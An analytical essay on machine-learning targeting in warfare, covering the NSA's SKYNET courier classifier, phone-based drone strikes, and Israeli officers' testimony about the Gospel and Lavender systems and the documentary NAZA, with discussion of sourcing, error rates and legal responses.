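SKYNET probably did not put Zaidan on the watchlist. He already had a watchlist number, which suggests an earlier intelligence file, and the slides contain no evidence for the al Qaeda label. The NSA declined to explain the label or to answer questions about SKYNET. Papers from bin Laden's house suggest that al Qaeda dealt with Zaidan as a journalist. In one letter, bin Laden told his deputies not to get involved in the details of a documentary Zaidan was planning. In another, he worried that Zaidan might be tracked without knowing it.

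The classifier may have worked in the narrow sense that it found a phone that behaved like a courier's, and surveillance of that phone might have led to al Qaeda's leaders. But it could not identify the reason for that behavior. The analysts' check did little to settle this, because it compared the scores with the government's existing suspicions. If Zaidan's label was wrong, the agency counted an earlier mistake as evidence that the classifier worked.

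### Criticism of the test, and the replies

In February 2016 the technology site Ars Technica published criticism of SKYNET by Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. According to Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016), Ball objected that there were very few known terrorists to train and test the model on. He added that if the NSA had used the same records for both, its assessment was "completely bullshit".

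The second objection applies only if the analysts tested the program on phones they had used to train it. According to the deck, they hid each courier phone from the program before testing on it. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* describes the same procedure of training on six couriers and searching for the seventh. It is unclear whether the analysts also kept the ordinary phones separate. A random forest can nearly memorise its training examples, so if the 100,000 phones used for testing had also been used for training, the measured false positive rate would be much lower than the rate in use.

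Ball's first objection is harder to answer. Catching half of seven phones means catching three or four, which is too few to reliably estimate how many other couriers the program would catch. Both news reports describe seven known terrorists, but the slide lists seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM identities. If one courier had used two of those pairs, training the program on one and testing it on the other would have made the test too easy. Couriers from a single network might also share habits that couriers elsewhere don't have.

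The replies mostly concerned what the NSA did with the scores. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* reports that Martin Robbins, writing in The Guardian, questioned whether and how SKYNET had contributed to targeting decisions. Popular Science argued that the government evidently wasn't treating every match as a threat to be killed, citing a total of 3,994 people killed by US drones in Pakistan since 2004, far below 99,000. It also noted that the NSA might since have improved the method or abandoned it.

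These replies answer the claim that a bad classifier was choosing thousands of people to die, but they leave open whether a high score ever helped put someone on a target list. According to Just Security, tools like SKYNET were probably one source among several, which seems the most plausible reading. Even then, an error in the score can still affect the decision. An analyst who sees a man's high score may read his other records with more suspicion, and a commander later in the process may not know that the suspicion started with a score.

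A person whose behaviour matches a courier's is also not necessarily a lawful target. Just Security points out that membership of a suspect network is not enough, since lawful targeting depends largely on what a person does. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires armies to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The Pentagon's law of war manual at the time rejected that presumption as a legal rule and called for commanders to decide in good faith on the information they had. Under that standard, much depends on whether the commander knows how uncertain a score is.

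### No known strike from a SKYNET score

No published document ties a SKYNET score to a particular strike. Finding couriers also had a use other than killing them, since living couriers could be followed to the people whose messages they carried.

Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who had survived five bombings in Syria in 2016, sued the US government, alleging that it had put them on its kill list. In June 2018 the US District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed Zaidan's claims in *Zaidan v. Trump*. The court accepted for the sake of argument that his name was on a SKYNET list, but called the inference that he was also on the kill list "mere speculation". Zaidan had not alleged that the United States had struck, or tried to strike, anyone on the SKYNET list.

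The court ruled on what Zaidan had alleged, before either side had to produce evidence. It did not find that the two lists were unconnected, and it allowed that some correlation was possible. It also rejected the government's argument that Zaidan couldn't rely on a purportedly classified document. But he had no other way to learn how the government used the scores, and without knowing that, he could not get his case to the stage where he could ask.

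The court let part of Kareem's case continue because of the five attacks. In January 2021 an appeals court dismissed that part too (Klehm, 2021, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*).

### Striking a phone

There is much stronger evidence that phone data led to deaths through a simpler technique, locating a phone that analysts have already linked to a suspect. In February 2014 The Intercept published an interview with an anonymous former drone operator who had worked with the NSA and served in a JSOC task force that hunted high-value targets.

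He described GILGAMESH, a device on a drone that locates a chosen SIM card or handset. NSA files from Snowden describe devices that imitate a cell tower and force a phone to connect. Schneier on Security's *Finding People's Locations Based on Their Activities in Cyberspace* explains that a circling drone can measure the phone's signal strength repeatedly, and each measurement gives an estimate of distance. According to The Intercept, this could place a phone to within 30 feet, or about nine metres.

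Even an accurate phone location could lead to the wrong person, because the link between a phone and its user was unreliable. The operator said that some targets had as many as 16 SIM cards attached to their names, while others, unaware that they were being tracked, lent their phones to friends, children or spouses. Some Taliban leaders mixed everyone's SIM cards in a bag at meetings and handed them out again at random. He said it was "really like we're targeting a cell phone" in the hope that the person holding it was "the bad guy".

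The operator said that both forms of intelligence required before a strike often relied on NSA data. In Yemen, where JSOC had almost no informants, the phone signal supplied the "find" and the drone's camera the "fix". The camera could show a man standing where the phone was, but usually not whether he was the intended target, as the uncertain death of Qari Munib in Afghanistan illustrates.

He estimated that signals intelligence had triggered almost 90 per cent of the strikes and night raids he worked on in Afghanistan, and said he knew this from the mission reports. The figure is from memory, covers only his own missions, and includes raids, in which soldiers could at least look at the person they had found. He thought mistakes were even more likely in Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan, but he inferred this from the shortage of informants there.

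He was more positive about the effects of the strikes, crediting the technology with killing terrorists and breaking up networks that made roadside bombs. He also said that innocent people had "absolutely" died because of it. He gave no number, and may not have been able to, because by his account the team knew after a strike that the phone had been there but not who had been holding it.

Documents support some of what he said. One NSA file from Snowden's collection credits geolocation with speeding up "numerous" kill chains in Afghanistan and with killing or capturing untold numbers of enemies. The SKYNET slides contain no such direct link to lethal operations. He also described 60-day strike authorisations more than a year before the Drone Papers showed the same limit. The Intercept kept both him and the Drone Papers source anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether they were the same person,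 but the Pentagon study in the Drone Papers is a separate record from his account.

The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions. National Security Council spokesperson Caitlin Hayden said that assessments never rested on "a single piece of information", but would not say whether the government ever ordered strikes without human sources. Her answer does not contradict the operator's complaint, because a phone signal and a video image are two pieces of information.

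The operator described trust in both the equipment and everyone who had handled a case before. When he told superiors that intelligence was rushed or wrong, they usually answered that JSOC wouldn't spend millions pursuing someone unless it was certain. He also quoted an NSA saying, "SIGINT never lies" (SIGINT is signals intelligence).

### What drone crews could see

Brandon Bryant spoke under his own name. For six years he was an Air Force sensor operator, the crew member who controls a drone's cameras, and worked on operations in Iraq, Afghanistan and Yemen. By the time he left in 2011, the Air Force had credited his squadron with killing 1,626 enemies. He said he was tormented by the civilian deaths he believed he and his squadron might have caused.

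The Intercept presented Bryant as support for the JSOC operator's account, but he could say little about the role of phone data. He said that targets had learned to change phones and SIM cards. Asked about the NSA, he said that crews "were never privy" to where their intelligence came from, and that he had "no clue" whether the agency had worked with them. His answers show that a person could help carry out strikes for years without being able to judge why the targets had been chosen.

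Bryant's best evidence concerns what he witnessed himself, including what his superiors told the crews. His squadron was helping JSOC hunt Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born cleric in Yemen, when he left in April 2011. Bryant recalled hearing that Awlaki was a traitor and that the president wanted him dead, and said he had wanted Awlaki dead too. He concluded only later that Awlaki, as a US citizen, had deserved a trial.

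The CIA and the military killed Awlaki that September, and a strike two weeks later killed his 16-year-old son. Bryant had already left, so he witnessed neither decision. In October 2013 he told a panel at the United Nations that he had been "party to" violating Awlaki's constitutional rights and called for independent investigations into the drone programme.

Mark McCurley, the former pilot, drew the opposite lesson from similar work and found the many human checks reassuring. The two men's accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a crew can follow its procedures carefully without knowing how the case against a target began.

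### Hayden's remark

The best-known remark on the subject came from General Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, in a debate on surveillance with the law professor David Cole at Johns Hopkins University on 1 April 2014. According to Just Security's *Video Clip of Former Director of NSA and CIA*, Cole had just quoted a former NSA lawyer's statement that with enough metadata "you don't really need content". ABC News' *Ex-NSA Chief* (2014) reports that Hayden called this "absolutely correct" and said, "We kill people based on metadata." He added, "But that's not what we do with this metadata."

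People often leave out the second half of Hayden's remark, as The Intercept did in its article on Zaidan. Hayden was defending the NSA's collection of Americans' phone records by saying that the agency used those records differently. *Experts discuss issues of privacy and security* (Jeffery, 2014), a report in the university's student newspaper, quotes him as saying "we kill people with metadata", but it includes the same qualification.

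As a former head of both agencies, Hayden was well placed to know that phone data contributed to killings, and he volunteered this in public. But he had left the CIA in 2009, three years before the date on the main SKYNET deck. He also didn't distinguish between choosing a person because of his phone records and using a phone to find someone already chosen, which is the practice the drone operator mainly described. Hayden did not say that anyone had died because of a score.

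## How the Israeli officers' accounts became public

Between 2023 and 2026, Israeli intelligence officers described their work to journalists, but the public had few documents to check their accounts against. Most of the American evidence, by contrast, came out as documents, with a few people to explain them. Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist, did much of the interviewing. He writes for +972 Magazine, an English-language site run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and for its partner Local Call.

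### Two reports during the war

On 30 November 2023, less than eight weeks after Hamas attacked Israel, the two sites published Abraham's investigation of the bombing of Gaza, including the army's use of the Gospel. He had interviewed seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, including people from military intelligence and the air force who had taken part in operations in Gaza. He also drew on testimony and data from Gaza and on official Israeli statements. Any of the seven who had left before the war could explain how the army used to prepare targets, but would have known only second-hand what officers did with them after 7 October.

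The six officers interviewed for the Lavender report of April 2024 had more similar experience, since all of them had served during the war and worked with AI-generated targets. Abraham shared their testimony before publication with the Guardian, which ran its own article the same day with a reply from the army. A second group of editors had therefore looked at the material, but both articles relied on the same six officers.

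Abraham kept his sources anonymous in both reports and gave little detail about how he had found them. Readers had to judge the officers by the jobs they described, how well their accounts agreed, and other public information. Unit 8200's commander had proposed a target-generating machine in a 2021 book, which makes it somewhat easier to believe officers who said they had used one.

Israeli journalists must also submit articles on certain security subjects to the military censor, who can ban an article or cut parts of it. By +972's count, the censor banned 613 articles in 2023 and partly cut another 2,703. Outlets may not reveal what the censor removed, so readers of the two reports cannot tell whether anything is missing. The published versions named the Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy? and described how officers worked with them. Passing the censor doesn't officially confirm these accounts,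 because the censor judges whether publication would harm national security rather than whether an article is accurate.

### The witnesses in *NAZA*

The film came out of the same reporting. In their +972 article *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) write that they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years and published some of the testimony almost immediately. They add in a statement on the festival's page, La Biennale di Venezia's *Naza* (2026), that many of the film's revelations first appeared in print in the months after 7 October. The seven sources of 2023, the six of 2024 and the 24 in the film therefore probably overlap, but the directors have not said by how many.

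Descriptions of the 24 differ slightly. The directors call most of them intelligence officers who worked remotely, behind screens. Ben Kimon (2026), in *‘Blood libel’*, reports that all 24 served in Unit 8200, while Mort, in *The film that’s dividing Israel*, says that most of them did.

They also did different jobs. Abraham and Szor mention people who carried out surveillance, calculated how many civilians were likely to die in a house, or cleared strikes. A review in Screen Daily, a film trade magazine, describes intelligence staff who gave information or technical expertise to the people ordering the attacks. This fits Szor's description of people who designed the systems and people who operated them, so the film seems to include both.

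Abraham told Screen Daily that finding the sources "wasn't easy" and that they took a long time to agree. Some were ashamed of what they had done and felt they should not keep it to themselves. Others spoke with some pride about the expertise they had gained in a sensitive unit. In their article, the directors describe people who believed they had taken part in serious crimes and wanted Israelis to face what the army had done for them. According to Mort, several of the witnesses attend democracy protests and oppose Benjamin Netanyahu's government.

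These motives don't all distort testimony in the same way. An officer who opposes the government or feels guilty might describe the system as harsher than it was. One who is proud of the work has less reason to do that, but might exaggerate how powerful the technology was. Agreement between the two kinds of witness would be stronger evidence than agreement among people who all regretted their service. Viewers of the film can't easily make this comparison because the directors chose not to dwell on motives, thinking it would shift attention away from the victims.

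All the witnesses feared retaliation by the state, so they insisted that the film-makers conceal their identities. The directors filmed them in secret on rooftops at night. Sales Ross (2026) notes in *Naza*, a review for Little White Lies, that darkness hides the witnesses' faces and that the film-makers altered their voices digitally. According to The Film Verdict, the festival added the film to its programme late to give the directors time to finish disguising the interviews.

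Abraham and Szor say they checked their allegations "multiple times with multiple individuals". The Guardian, which produced the film with James Wilson's company, has also referred to more than 100 sources and to classified documents. If that is accurate, the film-makers had much more evidence than the 24 interviews, but outsiders cannot examine most of it.

The military censor probably did not review the finished film. La Biennale lists it as a British production, and Israeli officials still had no complete copy several days after the premiere.

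### What the film added

The film is important partly because of who testifies in it. Abraham and Szor write that people could know what Israel had done in Gaza without hearing from soldiers, since the destruction was visible and Palestinians had described it for years. They wanted testimony from the people responsible because it would make the facts harder to deny. Szor said they used film because the army's spokesman had denied such allegations when newspapers published them, and Israelis might find it harder to ignore people speaking Hebrew on camera in Tel Aviv.

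Her argument is about persuasion, and filming a claim does not make it more accurate. But film can preserve some evidence that a printed quotation loses. Viewers can see the witnesses sketch on napkins the simulated buildings and street blocks they used to identify targets, and can hear the questions that led to some of the answers.

Some of the new testimony is about what officers knew of the people inside a house. One officer said he knew in real time of hundreds of cases in which families were going about their lives. He described a man talking to his wife, the sound of a television programme, prayer and a crying baby. He then cleared the bombing, and when asked why, he replied, "You understand that the objective is to destroy."

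Much of the debate about Lavender had concerned mistakes, such as men whom the software wrongly marked or whom officers barely checked. The film mentions a "15% error rate" that the army supposedly considered acceptable, but Abraham told Screen Daily that the real issue was the killing of civilians "with full knowledge". If he is right, a more accurate classifier would have prevented only some of the deaths, because striking correctly identified Hamas members at home could still have killed their families and neighbours.

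In their broadest conclusion, the directors write that in many cases the intended target was not in the house, and that "the killing itself was the point". The officer's answer supports this as an account of how he understood his own orders. It is weaker evidence of what the commanders who set the policy intended, unless he had heard it from them or seen it in writing. A target's absence might also result from poor intelligence or a delay between locating someone and striking.

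Speaking to Screen Daily, Szor imagined 40,000 targets with permission to kill at least 20 civilians for each, and said such a system would destroy Gaza and kill all its civilians. Multiplying the two numbers gives 800,000 deaths, around a third of Gaza's population and far above any reported toll. Her example shows how much killing the rules might have permitted, but it can't be used to estimate how many people died, because a limit on expected civilian deaths is the most that an officer may accept for a strike. Many strikes would fall below it, and the army might never attack many of the people on the list.

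Other testimony describes how militaries responded to doubt. Mort reports that when one soldier raised concerns, an officer told him to trust the system or everything would fall apart. The American drone operator who spoke to The Intercept in 2014 got a similar answer when he questioned intelligence. The two men worked for different armies with different technology, but neither reply gave them new information about the target.

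### Can outsiders trust the accounts?

Mort, who is sympathetic to the film and contributes opinion pieces to the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, concedes that viewers cannot verify its claims, a point the army has also made in rejecting them. She argues that much of the story is unlikely to be inaccurate because 24 men and women told essentially the same one. She has also heard that a leading Israeli non-governmental organisation holds similar interviews.

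Agreement between the accounts makes them more credible, but how much depends on facts the public doesn't have. Officers who worked in the same room could repeat the same rumour about an error rate. Their agreement would be much stronger evidence if they came from different units and described a rule that each had personally applied. It would also help to know how many people the directors approached, how many refused, and whether anyone contradicted the others. The 24 eventually agreed to talk to a critic of the war, so they aren't a representative sample of Unit 8200. This weakens claims about how common a practice was more than claims that it existed.

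The same few journalists were also behind all three disclosures. Abraham wrote both print reports and co-directed the film, and the Guardian received the Lavender testimony in advance and later produced *NAZA*. Sources may trust a reporter who has protected others, and someone who has studied the systems for three years can notice an answer that doesn't fit. But if Abraham misunderstood something in 2023, the mistake could have influenced his later questions, so the three publications shouldn't count as three independent confirmations. Interviews by the unnamed organisation could provide a better check if it published them and its witnesses were different people.

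HonestReporting, an advocacy group that criticises media coverage it considers unfair to Israel, has published a detailed attack on the film. In *The Real “NAZA”*, O'Donoghue (2026) accuses the directors of leading questions, selective quotation and doubtful calculations. Her best example, which is not about bombing, comes from an anonymous intelligence operative who says in the film that his unit looked for compromising information about Palestinians who brought complaints to the International Criminal Court. He answers "Definitely" when Abraham asks whether he knows of cases that complainants withdrew because of operations he took part in.

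As O'Donoghue points out, the film does not identify a case, a complainant, a date or a court record. The operative may be telling the truth, and naming a complainant could expose them both. But he was agreeing to a claim Abraham had worded, and the film gives viewers no way to test it. In May 2024, a joint investigation by +972, Local Call and the Guardian had described Israeli surveillance of the court, drawing on more than two dozen sources. This makes the operation more plausible but doesn't show that it made anyone withdraw a case.

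O'Donoghue also accuses the film of selectively editing remarks by Israel's president, Isaac Herzog. Outsiders can settle that dispute by comparing the film with a recording of the public speech. They cannot check the rooftop interviews this way, because only the film-makers and the witness know what was cut. The directors could answer some of these doubts by letting an independent reviewer read the full transcripts in confidence. The 24 witnesses could also complain through the press if the film had distorted their words, though they would risk their anonymity.

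Her other main complaint is that the film-makers did not put their allegations to the army before release. The critics have a good case here, because asking for a reply is normal practice in investigative journalism and an answer might have exposed a factual mistake. The Guardian had printed the army's response to the Lavender accounts in 2024, so the people involved were familiar with the practice. In the film's defence, many of its claims had been in print for years, and the army had published its own account of the Gospel and Lavender. Detailed questions might also have helped investigators work out who had spoken, although the film-makers could have asked about policies without describing particular witnesses. The omission is a fault in the reporting, but it doesn't make the testimony false, and the army has since had plenty of opportunity to reply.

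Three Israeli film-makers, Roy Danino, Hagai Gutman and Ariel Orbuch, have made a documentary in response. The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu demands investigation into 'NAZA' documentary participants* gives its title as both *NAZA: The Real Story* and *NAZA, The True Story*. According to the Prime Minister's Office, soldiers testify in it and refute "blood libels" against the army. Tzipi Hotovely, head of the government's National Public Diplomacy Directorate, gave the film-makers certificates of appreciation on 8 October 2026.

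Soldiers who speak in support of the army are also insiders, and their accounts raise the same questions about role and access. A soldier who fought on the ground may truthfully say that his unit took care to protect civilians, yet know nothing about how an intelligence officer in Tel Aviv approved an air strike. The rival film could directly contradict the witnesses in *NAZA* only if it included people who did the same jobs during the same months. The government's praise also makes the rival film harder to treat as an independent check, much as Abraham's openly stated views on the war give viewers reason to examine his editing.

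### From Venice to free streaming

*NAZA* premiered on 10 September 2026 and won the festival's Special Jury Prize two days later. Later that month, Ben-David (2026) reported in *Naza documentary to air free online next month* that the Guardian planned to stream the film free in November, after its cinema release, and that the makers would offer it free to Israeli cinemas. Mort wrote on 1 October that the film still hadn't been shown in Israel, where people were arguing mainly about its numbers.

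The free online release was still pending on 5 December. C21Media's *The Guardian to release Gaza doc for free on website* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that it had been moved from November to 7 December. KJLH's *‘NAZA’ sets global streaming release for free on ‘The Guardian’* (2026) reports that cinemas in more than 50 territories had sold over 1.6 million tickets, taking $15 million. The online version is due to have subtitles in more than 20 languages, including Hebrew and Arabic.

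### The army looks for the sources

Yehoshua (2026) reports in *IDF seeks Shin Bet help probing NAZA film, possible classified leaks* that the Israeli embassy in Rome warned about the film roughly a month before its premiere, and that attempts to stop the screening or counter it failed. The army learned the film's main contents from a report by the embassy's cultural representative, who had watched it. The army's spokesman then asked the directors for a full copy so that the army could respond.

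On 14 September the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, accused the film of spreading "blood libels". He ordered the chief military lawyer, Itai Ofir, to examine legal measures against the film and the people involved in it. He also ordered an inquiry into whether anyone had leaked classified material, and set up a separate team to answer the allegations. Officials told Ben Kimon that they were especially worried about Unit 8200, which works with foreign intelligence services and whose veterans have business connections abroad.

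The army was denying the allegations while searching for leaked secrets. These positions can be consistent, because a film can contain both real secrets and false claims. But the search is only weak evidence that the witnesses are genuine, since Zamir ordered it before the army had the full film or knew who the witnesses were. Outsiders had learned much more about the Drone Papers from Hale's prosecution, because the US government had to tie him to particular documents.

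Army officials also asked the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, for help. The agency replied that it would wait for a formal request. Yehoshua expected that request only after Ofir made a decision in coordination with the attorney general, Gali Baharav-Miara. Arutz 7's *The NAZA Film Affair* (2026), a Hebrew report, says the army had already begun checking where material might have come from. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Chief peruses investigation into 'NAZA' film, seeks Shin Bet support* adds that officials would try to identify the interviewees and find out whether any were still serving or in the reserves.

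The legal position was less clear than the public statements suggested. Hertz and Nisani (2026), in *Shin Bet Asked to Investigate the NAZA Affair*, a Hebrew article for the news site Kikar HaShabbat, reported Ofir's view that there was no basis for criminal prosecution unless someone had breached military secrecy rules or disclosed secrets. The article's subheading gives his view without that condition. Ofir also left open disciplinary action against soldiers who had disobeyed orders. The army's information-security department said it had not opened a criminal investigation because it had not seen the film and did not know who was in it.

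Zamir had told the intelligence directorate, the military lawyers and the air force to begin identifying the interviewees at once. The interviewees had asked for anonymity because they feared this kind of response. Some senior officers thought Zamir had made a mistake by attacking the film so fiercely before watching it, and that this could further damage public trust in the army.

The culture minister, Miki Zohar, asked the head of the Shin Bet to find out where Abraham and Szor had obtained their material, as a step towards possibly revoking their citizenship. He also wanted to know whether enemies such as Hamas had helped supply it. By mid-September someone in Ashdod had painted the directors' portraits on a wall with the word "traitors".

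On 11 October Netanyahu wrote to Zamir, Baharav-Miara and the Shin Bet's director, David Zini, demanding a comprehensive investigation of the film's participants and their prosecution for severe information-security offences, criminal defamation and damage to Israel's diplomatic and security interests. For the security charges, prosecutors would have to show that a witness had revealed protected information, and for defamation, that someone had made a defamatory claim. Although the same statement could hardly be both a genuine secret and a lie, a long interview might contain both.

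The headline of Euronews' *Benjamin Netanyahu orders prosecution of 'Naza' documentary interviewees* (2026) calls the letter an order, but the prime minister does not decide whether to prosecute, and the article's summary more accurately describes a call for a criminal investigation. Kikar HaShabbat's *In a Rare Move* (2026), another Hebrew report, notes that Netanyahu's government had dismissed Baharav-Miara, whose help he was now seeking, and that the High Court had reinstated her.

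Ofir publicly attacked the film at a conference of Jewish lawyers in early November. Ben Kimon (2026) reports in Hebrew, in *The Military Advocate General on the Film NAZA*, that Ofir called its picture of indifference to civilian deaths disconnected from reality. Ofir said he could judge this because his officers help approve targets and draft the army's orders. He argued that the army estimates civilian harm to prevent or reduce it, and that an indifferent army would attack without making such estimates.

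Ofir is also an insider, and unlike the film's witnesses he speaks under his own name. But his own staff take part in the process he was vouching for, and his job included advising whether its critics should face legal action. His argument about counting doesn't settle the main dispute, because the witnesses agree that the army estimated civilian deaths and object to how many it was willing to accept. As of early December, no criminal charges against the witnesses or the directors are publicly known.

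## How the officers say targets were generated

Before October 2023, Israeli intelligence used the term "human target" for a senior militant whom the army could kill at home even with civilians around him. To add a man to the target lists, an officer had to cross-check evidence of his rank, find his address and phone, and establish when he was at home. The sources for Abraham's Lavender report said these lists held a few dozen people. After the Hamas attack, they said, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, tens of thousands of people. B., a senior officer, said Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members and did not know who they were.

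The officers say software supplied the missing names and addresses. The Gospel recommended buildings, Lavender scored people, and Where's Daddy? signalled when a marked person came home. Abraham identifies some of the six officers by a letter and quotes others only as "one source", so two unlabelled remarks may come from the same person.

### The Gospel

The army was using the Gospel before the war. *'A mass assassination factory'* (Abraham, 2023) reported that the system could generate targets almost automatically and much faster than was previously possible. *When Algorithms Decide Who is a Target* (Kozlovski, 2024) quotes a source who said that it processed more data than tens of thousands of intelligence officers could. Neither that source nor the army has said publicly what the data were.

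Outsiders know less about the Gospel than about Lavender, as Taylor Woodcock and Rainer Rehak note in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org. Woodcock researches international law at the Asser Institute, and Rehak is a computer scientist at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. Rehak describes the Gospel as a system that classifies buildings by their use, such as homes, businesses or military sites.

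A building can count as military because of what is in it or who lives there, and each case needs different evidence. The 2023 sources said that systems like the Gospel allowed the army to strike, on a massive scale, homes where a single Hamas member lived, even a junior one. A family's house could become a target through either the Gospel or Lavender, so the usual summary, that the Gospel finds buildings and Lavender finds people, is a little too simple.

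The best-known figures for the Gospel's output come from Aviv Kochavi, who led the army until January 2023, rather than from a whistleblower. Discussing the May 2021 war in Gaza, he said the system produced up to 100 targets a day, compared with around 50 a year from human analysts, and that the army attacked half of the new targets. GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research institute, gives the same figures for output.

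The comparison probably exaggerates the software's contribution. Kochavi compared a wartime rate with a yearly total that included long quiet periods, and he didn't say whether "target" meant the same thing in both cases. The machine may also have drawn on files that analysts had built up over years. But the officers' accounts support the general claim that target production rose steeply.

It is harder to tell whether producing targets faster caused more destruction. GRIP points out that the destruction might have been the same without AI, given the scale of Israel's retaliation, and that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. One detail in the Lavender report suggests the supply of targets did matter. B. said his superiors shouted at officers for more targets because the army was using them up very quickly. If he is right, a slower process would have left the air force with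 fewer people to attack, unless commanders had chosen to bomb something else.

### How Lavender scored people

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender learned which features were common among people Israeli intelligence already regarded as members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then searched for those features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

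The officers said little about which features counted, apart from patterns of communication. The examples commentators usually repeat, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones and addresses, come from the book by Unit 8200's commander, which does not mention Lavender by name. Rehak gives a longer list of data that Israel holds on Gaza, including phone locations, video, payments and family relationships, but he credits press investigations for it. No public source gives the features or their weights.

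Some of the book's examples would have become much less useful once the bombing began. One officer said that Palestinians change phones all the time in war because they lose them or give them to a friend or a wife. Most of the population also had to leave home. If Lavender counted new phones and new addresses as suspicious, ordinary displaced families would have looked more like militants, unless the army adjusted for this.

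Rehak identifies the method as positive-unlabeled learning, in which the program has confirmed examples of members but none of civilians. The program can measure how closely someone resembles the confirmed members, but turning that resemblance into a probability of membership also requires knowing what share of all members have been confirmed.

Suppose that 100 people have the same profile and 20 of them are known members. If intelligence has found a quarter of all members, and those it has found are typical of the rest, about 80 of the 100 belong to the group. If it has found half of all members, about 40 do. By B.'s account, the army didn't know who the junior members were, so it would have struggled to estimate what share it had found. The members it did know may also have been more senior, with different habits. A score of 80 therefore doesn't necessarily mean an 80 per cent chance that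 someone was a militant.

Woodcock says that the score expresses the probability that a person belongs to a militant group or is close to one. A fighter's brother may be close to a group without belonging to it. The officers told Abraham that Lavender sometimes mistakenly marked militants' relatives, police and civil defence workers, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned.

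One source, who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender, traced some of these mistakes to the training examples. He said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. Civil defence workers probably communicate in similar ways, so including some as examples would tend to raise the scores of the rest. He warned that including them would also make the program more likely to select other civilians whose communications looked similar.

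He is the only source for this claim, which is also the only part of the Lavender report from someone described as having worked with the system's developers. The other officers could see whom Lavender marked, but would not necessarily have known what data it was trained on.

### The 37,000 people

Four of the six officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. That is about 1.6 per cent of Gaza's population. The Guardian, which had the same testimony, dates the figure to "one stage early in the war".

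B. called 37,000 the peak and said that the numbers "changed all the time". Later writers have sometimes left out this qualification. An article for the Lieber Institute at West Point, for example, presents the peak as a minimum, referring to "at least 37,000" in the first six weeks.

The figure also doesn't measure how many people the army attacked. The army still had to locate a marked person, and B. said officers had to consider the expected civilian deaths before a strike. C., another officer, said when one attack fell through, there were always "another 36,000 waiting".

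The army denied having a kill list. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System ‘Lavender’ to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets* quotes its statement that Lavender was not a list of confirmed operatives whom it could attack. This doesn't directly contradict the officers' figure of 37,000, since they also described those people as suspects whom software had marked. The dispute is mainly about how much more anyone had to establish before bombing them.

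### Where the 10 per cent came from

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence, Abraham reports. Until then, officers had used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool.

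The test measured precision, the share of Lavender's selections that were correct. If one in ten of the 37,000 selections was wrong, the list contained about 3,700 false positives. That would be about 0.16 per cent of the other 2.27 million people in Gaza, so, as with SKYNET, the error rate looks tiny when measured against everyone else. The staff sampled only people Lavender had selected, so they could not tell from the test how many real members it had missed.

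With a few hundred cases, chance alone makes the estimate imprecise. If the staff checked 300 people and found 30 mistakes, the true error rate could reasonably be between 6.6 and 13.4 per cent. On a list of 37,000 people, that would mean roughly 2,400 to 5,000 mistakes.

A bigger uncertainty is what the staff counted as a mistake. Abraham describes the sample as a test of affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere in the article he writes that the wrong 10 per cent were not members of its military wing. In *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, a summary for Fortune, Meyer (2024) writes that the system was 90 per cent accurate "in identifying militants". Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil servants. If the staff accepted any link to Hamas as correct, they would have counted a police officer on the list as a success, and the share of non-fighters would have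 been above 10 per cent.

The staff may also have relied on the same intelligence as Lavender. If an old file wrongly attributed a phone to a militant, anyone reading it could repeat the mistake. None of the officers told Abraham what evidence the staff used, how long they spent on each case or how they treated cases they couldn't settle. An independent check would have needed evidence that Lavender had not used, such as captured membership records.

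The 3,700 figure also combines an error rate and a list size that may date from different times. The test took place about two weeks into the war, but the list changed constantly and nobody has dated its peak precisely. The error rate at that peak could have been higher or lower. The figure illustrates what "90 per cent accurate" means on such a long list, but it is not a count of wrongly marked people or an estimate of how many the army killed.

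The army could in principle have updated the error rate during the war by checking whom each strike had killed. The officers say it had stopped these checks for junior targets to save time, so they often did not know whether the intended person had died.

### Moving the threshold and changing the definition

B. described two ways the army could lengthen the list. On days when too few people scored high enough, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At other times officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the machine began to list police officers and civil defence staff. He thought it a waste to bomb them, because they helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers.

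Another officer complained that the boundary was vague. He asked whether someone who had left Hamas, or who helped it without a salary, should count as an operative. But only B. said that the army lowered the threshold to meet demand, and only he linked a change in the definition to a change in who was on the list. Both claims are plausible, since any system that ranks people needs a cut-off, but his testimony is the only public evidence that commanders moved it under pressure.

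The table shows how each change would affect the list and its error rate. Only the first total and its 10 per cent error rate come from the officers, and the other numbers are invented. The narrow definition covers only the military wing, while the broad one also includes police and civil defence workers.

| | People marked | Wrong under the narrow definition | Wrong under the broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
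| Original list | 37,000 | 3,700 (10%) | 1,700 (5%) |
| Lower threshold | 47,000 | 7,700 (16%) | 4,700 (10%) |
| Program trained on the broad definition | 45,000 | 11,700 (26%) | 1,700 (4%) |

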